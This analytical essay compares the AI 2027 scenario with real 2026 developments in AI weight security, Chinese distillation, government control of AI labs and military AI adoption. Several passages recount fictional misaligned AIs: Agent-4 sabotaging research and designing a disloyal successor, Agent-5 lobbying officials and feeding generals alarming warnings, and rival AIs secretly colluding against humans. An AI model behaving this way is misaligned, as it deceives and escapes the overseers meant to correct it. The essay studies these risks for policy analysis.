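The chip shortage limits experiments most. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments, so a thief with far fewer chips could still run many copies as AI researchers.

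Hacking, unlike research, needs few experiments. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. A thief could use that ability almost immediately, so the theft narrows the gap more in cyberwarfare than in research.

A real Chinese developer might gain less from stealing a model than DeepCent does, because the real gap in computing power is probably wider than the one in the story. A single theft would probably shrink the American lead for some months but leave China just as short of computing power.

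### How well companies guard their weights

Protection against model theft is usually measured on the five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 2 also stops low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, and level 3 stops leading criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states.

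Leading companies are not close to that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a December 4 *Financial Times* report that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both below level 3. The rating comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, but on either account neither company could reliably keep out a determined state.

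*AI 2027* got this part about right. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches security level 3 in mid-2026, and its Agent-2 model is stolen in February 2027. The two real companies are now about as secure as OpenBrain was at the time of the theft, or slightly less secure.

Better security can slow AI development and make safety problems harder to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalization the central way to protect research ideas. Each person sees only what the job requires, so a researcher is less likely to notice a pattern like the one in the Agent-4 memo, where several odd results became alarming only when someone put them together. Their highest security levels could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government help.

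But companies can disclose a model's dangers without revealing how to build it. Toner listed information that they should share with the public, the government or outside auditors, including test results, progress in automating AI research, and employees' warnings. Very little of it overlaps with the trade secrets that a rival would want. Fear of spies was therefore a reason for OpenBrain to secure its weights and vet its staff, but not to fire safety sympathizers who might report a danger.

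### What Chinese companies have taken

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a leading American model. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a skillful theft might go unnoticed, and a company or government that discovered one could have reasons to keep quiet.

The thefts that Toner described to the Senate were of information other than the models themselves. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of taking large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Only the Google case has a stated connection to China.

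The evidence of distillation is much more extensive. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that it saw signs of continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek, as Defense One (2026) reported. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

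How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is less clear. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quoted the agencies as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Five months earlier, Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warned against assuming that their advances rest only on theft. The agencies may have better information. A count of exchanges measures how hard the companies tried, but it can't show how much worse their models would have been without distillation.

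The Chinese state also plays a smaller part than in the story, where the leadership orders the theft. CyberScoop reported that, according to the agencies, Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but doesn't direct it.

Even so, the political reaction to distillation already resembles the one in *AI 2027*. In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions over such copying, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) described. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from foreign theft, The Next Web reported in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if America tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The commercial contest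 became a security matter without any known theft of weights, so a scenario writer could use distillation alone to explain a military presence at an AI company.

### If secrets leak anyway

Officials often cite Chinese theft as a reason to race harder, but it can equally be a reason not to. If a rival can copy the leader's newest model, each advance by the leader also advances the rival, and the leader stays ahead only until the next theft. Toner told the Senate that the United States "cannot lead if adversaries have easy access to our best technology."

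Racing may also make theft more rewarding. In *AI 2027*, Chinese planners hold off on stealing Agent-1 because they expect OpenBrain to build something better. If a company trains a much stronger model before it can protect that model, thieves have more to gain. If the model is misaligned, the theft also creates a second place from which it might escape.

Supporters of racing can answer that the most important part of the US lead is its chips, and that spies can copy weights and ideas but not a data center. Mahmood (2026), who argues for American primacy, told a House committee that Chinese companies lack the capital, talent and chips to compete directly. This is a good answer, and *AI 2027* supports it. But a short pause does little to endanger a lead that rests on chips.

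Theft also weakens the case for one country stopping alone. Once a rival has a copy of a dangerous model, shutting down the original doesn't remove the danger, as the President discovers too late in the 2026 scenario. A government that wants to be able to stop later has to secure the weights first. Companies are at or below level 3, and the strongest protections may be years away, so this would mean holding back the most capable models until security is good enough to protect them.

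## Government control of AI projects

Officials become involved in an AI project when the government helps with its security, and in several scenarios their role grows until they decide whether a suspect AI stays switched on. Most of these scenarios involve soft nationalization, in which the state directs private AI companies, without owning them, through contracts, security rules or emergency powers.

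### Six degrees of state involvement

| Degree | What the government controls | Who decides whether to stop a dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts | What it buys and on what terms | The company |
| Security clearances | Who may work on the models | The company |
| Joint oversight committee | A share of the main decisions | Company leaders and officials together |
| Forced merger | Which projects continue and who gets the chips | The leaders of the merged project, including officials |
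| State ownership | The company itself | The government |
| Government laboratory | A project that it sets up and staffs | The government |

A government can skip some of these steps or combine them. The joint committee is the step that matters most for an AI takeover, because officials then get a vote on whether to stop the project.

In *AI 2027*, the United States goes through the first four degrees in about a year. The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027, a staffer's memo offers the President options up to full nationalization, but tech industry leaders among his advisers warn that nationalizing OpenBrain would destroy what makes it productive. Security clearances follow in May. In October, the White House amends OpenBrain's contract to create the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees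 protest. The forced merger happens in November, and only in the slowdown ending.

In AI 2027, China's government takes control of AI projects earlier and more fully than the US government does. In mid-2026 China's leader orders AI companies to share information, and over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The state sends more than 80% of new AI chips to a single secure site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where researchers will also live. AI 2027 describes this centralization as China's only advantage by August 2027, because American companies together have seven times as much computing power.

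The *Arms Race* scenario by Özcan and colleagues, with its two secret state projects, is near the top of the scale on both sides.

### The law behind a forced merger

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have since stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. The Act's most important power for AI is the power to compel companies to accept contracts. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the government can do this when the contracts are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense," and this may be enough to centralize AGI development.

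In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This goes much further than making a company accept a contract, and the AI Futures Project concedes in its notes that it would be a "political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. In the story, they accept token payments and file no lawsuits in exchange for places in the merged project for themselves and much of their staff.

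The merger is therefore a bargain backed by a threat. A chief executive who believed his company could win might refuse, and a few months in court could use up the time the merger was supposed to gain. This makes the merger a less reliable way to pause and stay ahead than the slowdown ending suggests.

### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state AGI project in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presents it mainly as a prediction that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't expect literal nationalization. Companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture, while a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location.

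He also argues that such a project would be better than the alternatives. Only the state can provide the vetting, surveillance and physical protection needed to keep out Chinese spies, and he thinks this reason is sufficient by itself. Superintelligence would also be a weapon, and he thinks no chief executive should command it. Competing companies could race one another through an intelligence explosion, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety.

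Aschenbrenner describes the dilemma that such a project would face, which is almost the same as the committee's in *AI 2027*. Tests of an AI's alignment look ambiguous, and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then the project receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would handle this well, only that startups would handle it worse. He would give the decision to officials, but he doesn't show that they would choose to wait.

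In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this recommendation and opposes such a race. The commission specifically asked for multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. These measures are at the bottom of the scale of government control, although the program's name suggests a government laboratory like the ones that built the atomic bomb. OpenBrain's contract in *AI 2027* has the same priority rating.

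The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Like Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris believe that the United States has no real lead until it secures its AI companies. Most of the energy, defense and security experts they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run an AI project day to day, so the paper proposes a public-private partnership. The Energy Department would supervise, companies would build the AI, and investors would earn returns from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, because investors have too little reason to fund them.

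The plan would probably intensify the race. A superintelligence project would use too much power to hide, so Harris and Harris expect China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project. They want the United States to disrupt Chinese projects from the start. They favor a long lead partly because it would leave more time to learn how to control the AI. But a country under constant attack has less reason to trust its rival to use that time for safety, and more reason to cut corners itself.

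*Against Aschenbrenner* objects more broadly that treating AI as a matter of national security favors extraordinary measures, often military ones. That would affect who joins a state project and what they count as a danger.

### What happens to a warning

In January 2027, apart from spies, only 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials know the full extent of Agent-2's abilities. Only ten of those 200 work on alignment, and five of the officials come from the government's AI safety institute. Britain's institute does not know about these abilities, because OpenBrain agreed to share models with it before deployment and then defined deployment as public release.

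Security rules meant to keep China out also exclude the people best able to test the AI, so the project has few experts and hardly anyone can judge the memo about Agent-4 when it appears in September. In the slowdown ending, several dozen outside researchers increase the project's alignment expertise fivefold and help to expose Agent-4.

Officials on the inside also tend to see the danger in terms of the rival country. In August, the White House assigns a small group to plan for an AI that goes rogue. The intelligence agencies worry most that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. The planners and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers, so the exercise has some value. But the government puts most of its effort into winning the race, and officials would rather extend the American lead than negotiate a treaty.

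Government involvement also gives the safety researchers a second chance to argue for stopping. In September, OpenBrain's leaders hear the case for stopping and carry on. A month later, the researchers can make the same case to a committee that includes officials, and in one ending they win. The government can then stop other American companies from taking advantage of the pause, which OpenBrain's leaders can't do.

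However, the second hearing happens only because someone breaks the secrecy rules. The White House is already nervous, but the outcry over the leak helps lead to the committee and, in the slowdown ending, its vote. If everyone at OpenBrain had kept quiet, the government would still have had the power to stop Agent-4, but much less reason to do so.

Harris and Harris propose rules that would make warnings less dependent on leaks. Overseers would talk to technical researchers directly and constantly, and the project would protect whistleblowers and impose a duty to report problems. Their interviews suggest that this would be an improvement, since dozens of people in government and at AI companies complained that company leaders and policy teams filter what officials hear. State involvement could therefore let more people learn of a danger, provided that officials want to hear about it.

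They also want the project to be able to halt if there is evidence of a serious security breach, an AI that may be too difficult to control, or failing oversight. They would build in these checks well before anyone needs them. In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide what counts as enough evidence while DeepCent is two months behind. It would have been under less pressure if it had set a threshold a year earlier. It could still have waived that threshold, but it would have had to explain why.

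### One Western project or several

Merging the Western projects would leave fewer teams in the race, which tends to reduce the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A single Western project would have only foreign rivals, and it could use the chips of all its former competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could pool about 50% of the world's AI computing power, out of the 70% it has, because the rest of its share is too scattered or is needed for critical work.

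But a merger also removes alternatives. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with several competing AIs, the President can shut down Agent-4 partly because Elaris Labs has another strong model. If he had merged the companies a year earlier, he might have had only Agent-4 and its older versions. Separate projects can also test each other's models and notice different warning signs.

Centralization has mixed effects on security. In *AI 2027*, it quickly gives DeepCent a high level of security but also creates a single point of failure, so DeepCent has to add internal checks and work more cautiously. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, finds it unclear whether centralization would improve security or reduce racing. It tentatively argues against a single project, mainly because such a project would concentrate power.

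A government could stop domestic AI companies from racing one another by ordering them all to pause instead of merging them. Keeping the companies separate would leave a second model available, but it would give up the extra chips that a merger provides, so the appeal of this option depends on how close the foreign rival is.

The AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, also has governments restrain AI development. It recommends, rather than predicts, that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader commented on the announcement that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the companies. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it to private companies, and that one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. This argument supports the need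 for government control better than the need for ownership, since a government can forbid a company to build something without owning it.

### A few people in charge

A state project that kept control of its AI could still end in dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home. Racing makes this risk worse, because a project that has to be fast and secret can't consult the public.

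Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. Laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent this, and nobody proposes to check the government by giving private companies nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against trusting chief executives but a weaker one for trusting a state that has superintelligence, because the checks he lists work only while rulers need other people to carry out their orders. The AI Futures Project points out that once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human military, what soldiers are willing to do no longer matters. A ruler could also replace officials with loyal AIs.

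*AI 2027* describes two main ways to seize power. Someone in a senior post could openly put himself at the top of the AI's chain of command. Or a few insiders could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to its successors. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee guards against both. Every member must approve any change to the AI's written principles and can read the logs of what anyone asks the AI. Overseers who check Safer-1's reasoning for misaligned thoughts could also find a hidden loyalty there.

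These measures protect the members from one another and help keep power with 10 to 20 executives and officials. This isn't an AI takeover, because humans remain in control, but most people might see little difference between the two.

A merger can also start a race among the members of the merged project. The AI Futures Project imagines how such members might justify seizing power. An executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AIs loyal to himself, and the President might think the same of the chief executive, whom nobody elected. Like the two countries, each fears that his rival will act first, and a member who wants to act first has little reason to support a pause.

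### How far governments have gone

US government laboratories have large AI computers but aren't trying to build AGI. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. CSET (2025) described new machines planned for three of the laboratories in partnership with technology companies. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips and far less computing power than the biggest private data center. A machine at Los Alamos will run classified simulations of nuclear weapons.

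In February 2026, the Pentagon gave its supplier Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. If the company refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it, according to ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026). *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

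The Pentagon went ahead with the label. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). There appears to be no public report that the government used the Defense Production Act against the company.

Aschenbrenner's argument about command gives the Pentagon some support, because in a democracy elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the military fights. But the dispute is a bad sign for whether AI companies will give warnings and the government will heed them. In *AI 2027*, the government tightens its control partly because it fears a misaligned AI. In this dispute, the US government threatened to use emergency powers to remove Anthropic's restrictions. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton,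 2026) points out that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Other suppliers have now seen that objecting can lead to the same designation.

US policymakers have also considered ways to oversee AI without running the companies. In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a leading developer then proposed a stronger CAISI that would evaluate the most advanced models and measure how far AI is improving itself. Such a body could warn the government without giving officials control of the AI.

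As of early December 2026, the United States has reached the first degree, defense contracts. It has taken some steps toward the second, including the June order for the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from theft. It has threatened to use the law that a forced merger would rely on, but only to obtain a product. There is no public sign of a joint management committee or a general clearance requirement. This is close to *AI 2027*, where the Pentagon is still expanding its contracts in late 2026. It is also still consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government project would begin between late 2026 and 2028.

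China has tightened control over people more visibly than over companies. Harris and Harris cite reports from early 2025 that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local governments told headhunters not to approach its staff, and that prospective investors first had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee. These controls resemble the clearance stage. There is less evidence of the merger that begins in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. The six Chinese developers named in September's advisory on distillation were still separate companies.

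Some people want the US government to seize American AI companies for reasons other than fear of China. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman urges the American left to nationalize them, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. A government that seized the companies for that reason could have the same power to stop a dangerous AI as one that feared China, while being less committed to beating a rival.

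## Pressure to deploy AI in the military and the economy

Countries can race to build more capable AI, and also to deploy it in armies, factories and government offices, which gives it power. The Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027* is mainly about building, since it lets Agent-4 continue its research inside OpenBrain's data centers. A misaligned AI there can sabotage experiments or design a disloyal successor, but it still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that also commands weapons and runs factories is much harder to switch off.

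Countries can race to develop AI without racing to deploy it, or the reverse. A country could build a superintelligence and keep it isolated, or pause its research and still give an AI it barely understands control of its drones. The takeover in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* requires both development and deployment. In December 2027 of that scenario, Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designed, could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down.

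### From adviser to commander

The handover takes about a year. In November 2027, Agent-5 shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy, including weapons research and untraceable cyberattacks on China, and the committee agrees. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and almost all of them do for hours a day. The AI Futures Project chose to make Agent-5 extremely good at ordinary lobbying rather than able to talk anyone into anything.

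In AI 2027, officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations by mid-2028. Agent-5 then convinces the military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, robots and hypersonic missiles, and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist China's within a few months. The generals are uneasy about letting AI act without a person's approval, but they allow it. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument. The leading AIs on the two sides have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans, so the warnings from each side help both AIs.

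Of these steps, the military handover depends most on the race with China. Without a rival, Agent-5 would have no enemy weapons to warn the generals about, but officials would still want a brilliant adviser and OpenBrain would still want to sell its products.

The handover of weapons to AI comes late in the scenario. The AI Futures Project describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, well before the robots exist. By then, the people who could stop Agent-5 trust it, and the weapons later leave them physically unable to stop it. A government that kept AI out of its weapons but relied on it for every briefing would therefore still be in danger.

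### A million robots a month

In the scenario AI 2027, the US and China both create special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following instructions that an AI called Agent-5 gives them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity is used to expand production further, and the rest is used to make weapons and consumer goods.

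In the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, since the United States builds about a million cars a month. Robot output in the scenario is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028, only a few months later. At the same ratio, that would take as much factory capacity as the entire American car industry.

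The zones could not grow that fast on their own. The AI Futures Project estimates that a self-contained robot economy would double in about a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take more than three years. The build-up therefore relies on converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War, and on the people who work in them.

The build-up may be slower than in the story. Fearon (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that turning even a brilliant weapon design into a working force takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. An AI that managed every factory could settle some of those disagreements, but it would still have to wait for machines to arrive. If Fearon is right, the AI would depend on people for years longer. The extra time would help only if people used it to check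 whether they should trust the AI.

### Deployment after a careful decision

The slowdown ending has much the same build-up, although OpenBrain has by then replaced Agent-4 with safer models. In February 2028, its Safer-3 model tells American leaders that they could hold back their AIs and let China overtake them, deploy the AIs aggressively until the US could crush China, or make a deal. The President chooses aggressive deployment, which the scenario calls "We win, they lose." Both countries open special economic zones, and the Pentagon gets first claim on the robots.

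Deciding to build AI carefully doesn't lead to deploying it carefully, because an AI that seems trustworthy makes deployment look safer at home, while the rival's deployment looks as threatening as before. The race also cuts safety checks short. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April, AIs have written most of the case that it is safe. Some people beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind.

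Humans keep control in this ending because they were right that Safer-4 was aligned. If they had been wrong, they would already have given factories and an army to a misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project concedes that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

China's leaders also come to trust their AI, DeepCent-2, and bring it into the military and the government, but it is misaligned. Around 2030, their AI systems sabotage the effort to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a coup supported by drones overthrows the leaders.

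### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Both can end up less safe even if neither wants a war. In *AI 2027*, the US and China each arm because the other is arming, and by 2029 both have the weapons their AIs had warned about.

AI may make this problem worse because a country can count a rival's bombers in satellite photographs but can't judge what its AI models can do that way. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

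*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 theory of why states go to war to the separate problem of sudden advantages. War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer a deal. Deals fail when states hide their true strength, or when one of them can't commit to keeping the deal.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 (the numbers here are invented). Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. Each can therefore expect 40 from a war, so both would do better with an even split, which gives them 50 each. Now suppose that one country will be able to win any war next year. It can promise to leave the other country its 50, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. The other country can expect 40 if it attacks now and perhaps nothing if it waits.

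Automation also leaves less time to correct a mistake. In another chapter of the same 2025 volume, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In such a war, automated systems on both sides would react to each other and do serious harm before any human understood what was happening. A hotline between leaders might be too slow to help.

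Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until a late stage, an attack might not destroy the rival's program, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. This is the situation China faces in *AI 2027*.

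### Nuclear command and Fearon's reply

A country that has only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch may be tempted to let AI decide. Several governments have given assurances against this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground. An AI that isn't superintelligent could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary might manipulate it.

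Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, partly because a disarming first strike would be hard to carry out. The attacker would have to destroy every hidden weapon at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the plan would succeed only about 37% of the time.

The defender could make the attack harder still by adding decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If missile defenses became too good, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon expects this to remain true even against a country with AGI.

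This is a strong argument against racing out of fear of conquest. It is less reassuring about accidents, because some countermeasures are dangerous. Fearon mentions programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, and compares this to *Dr. Strangelove*. He also accepts that a race to restore deterrence could raise the risk of war.

His argument concerns one state attacking another, so it has little bearing on an AI takeover. He writes that he has no considered view on AIs that threaten security as agents in their own right. He also acknowledges that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders could defeat the precautions he describes. Agent-5 doesn't need that ability, because the generals let it into the military themselves. A deterrent that can restrain a foreign government gives little protection against an AI that already helps run the armed forces.

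### How far the Pentagon has gone

The American military adopted AI quickly in the second half of 2026. The June presidential memorandum ordered agencies to protect leading models and to adopt AI faster. New procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect in September (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). In October the Pentagon launched a trial in which AI manages its handling of classified information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

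The largest change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still a plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, and it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, Peniston reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Each armed service will also create its own component, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). By December, an internal memo had set deadlines for the work, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

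Simple software with no long-term aims can choose a drone's target, so a command for autonomous weapons doesn't by itself put a general-purpose AI in charge of anything. But it would create weapons that such an AI could later control. The trial with classified information is closer to the early steps in *AI 2027*, where AI gains influence through office work.

### Rules on human control

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 version, these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That wording doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Some weapons need a review by senior officials, but Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required this review for any weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive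 most of the review "in cases of urgent military need."

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 describes an urgent military need to the generals, who could then waive the review and decide that very little human judgment was appropriate against such fast weapons. The directive would slow them down only if someone in authority doubted Agent-5's warning.

The rules may soon change, because the June memorandum orders an update of the directive, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, so fewer suppliers will be able to object. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said that AI systems in use must be "robust, steerable, controllable."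 By contrast, the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as removing guardrails. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored a more modest update, while noting that people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't explain what human judgment would involve, NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

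China's best-known commitment also concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The agreement is useful, but it doesn't cover the advice that informs the decision. A leader could keep to it and still launch missiles because an AI had wrongly reported an attack.

Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn of losing ground to competitors. The case for military adoption also rests on more ordinary reasons. The White House pointed to surging demand for AI, and the memo behind the classification trial cited "dysfunction" caused by outdated procedures. The Pentagon might therefore hand over a good deal of work to AI even without competition from China. Brundage acknowledges that slow procurement and a strong preference for human control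 may delay military adoption, but he expects the disadvantage of being more cautious than other countries to become intolerable.

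## What pro-race essays and takeover stories share

Several essays that urge the United States to win the race also express the fear of falling behind a less cautious rival. The best known is *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the survival of the free world depends on America and its allies reaching superintelligence before China. In *AI 2027*, the same race can end with AIs killing almost everyone. The two works describe nearly the same next few years, although they seem to be on opposite sides.

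### Five shared premises

| Premise | In Aschenbrenner's essay | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon | AGI around 2027 | Superintelligence in December 2027 |
| Progress will be explosive | A century of military progress in less than a decade | Nine months from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence |
| The first to arrive can dominate | A lead of one to three years could be decisive, and perhaps one of months | Officials fear that a six-month lead could leave a country defenseless |
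| China is close and will steal what it can | China can outbuild the US and steal its algorithms and model weights | China steals Agent-2 and trails by two months |
| Governments will step in | A government project by 2027 or 2028 | A joint Oversight Committee in October 2027 |

This agreement is weak evidence that the premises are true, because Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, are both former OpenAI researchers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a later date, putting the chance of AI outdoing humans at nearly all tasks at 50% by 2047. Estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

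Aschenbrenner believes that a lead would be decisive, whereas in *AI 2027* it is mainly the characters who believe this. Leaders in Beijing, for example, conclude that small differences in AI today will lead to critical gaps in military power later. The story's account of a race could therefore be realistic even if those leaders were wrong.

The two works also give different reasons for China being close. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought Chinese-made chips were good enough. In *AI 2027*, China has plenty of electricity but only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its own chips are about three years behind. The real gap between the largest American and Chinese data centers fits *AI 2027* better. If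 chips are holding China back, the United States has less need to hurry than Aschenbrenner thought.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to treat AI as a security emergency, but commercial deals and looser export controls suggest they have not.

### How a lead could become decisive

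Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. Tiny drones might find and sabotage an enemy's nuclear weapons, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

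A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual pace. At that rate, a two-month lead like OpenBrain's would equal only 20 months of military progress at the usual pace. For a two-month lead to open a 20-year gap, military technology would have to advance 120 times as fast as usual.

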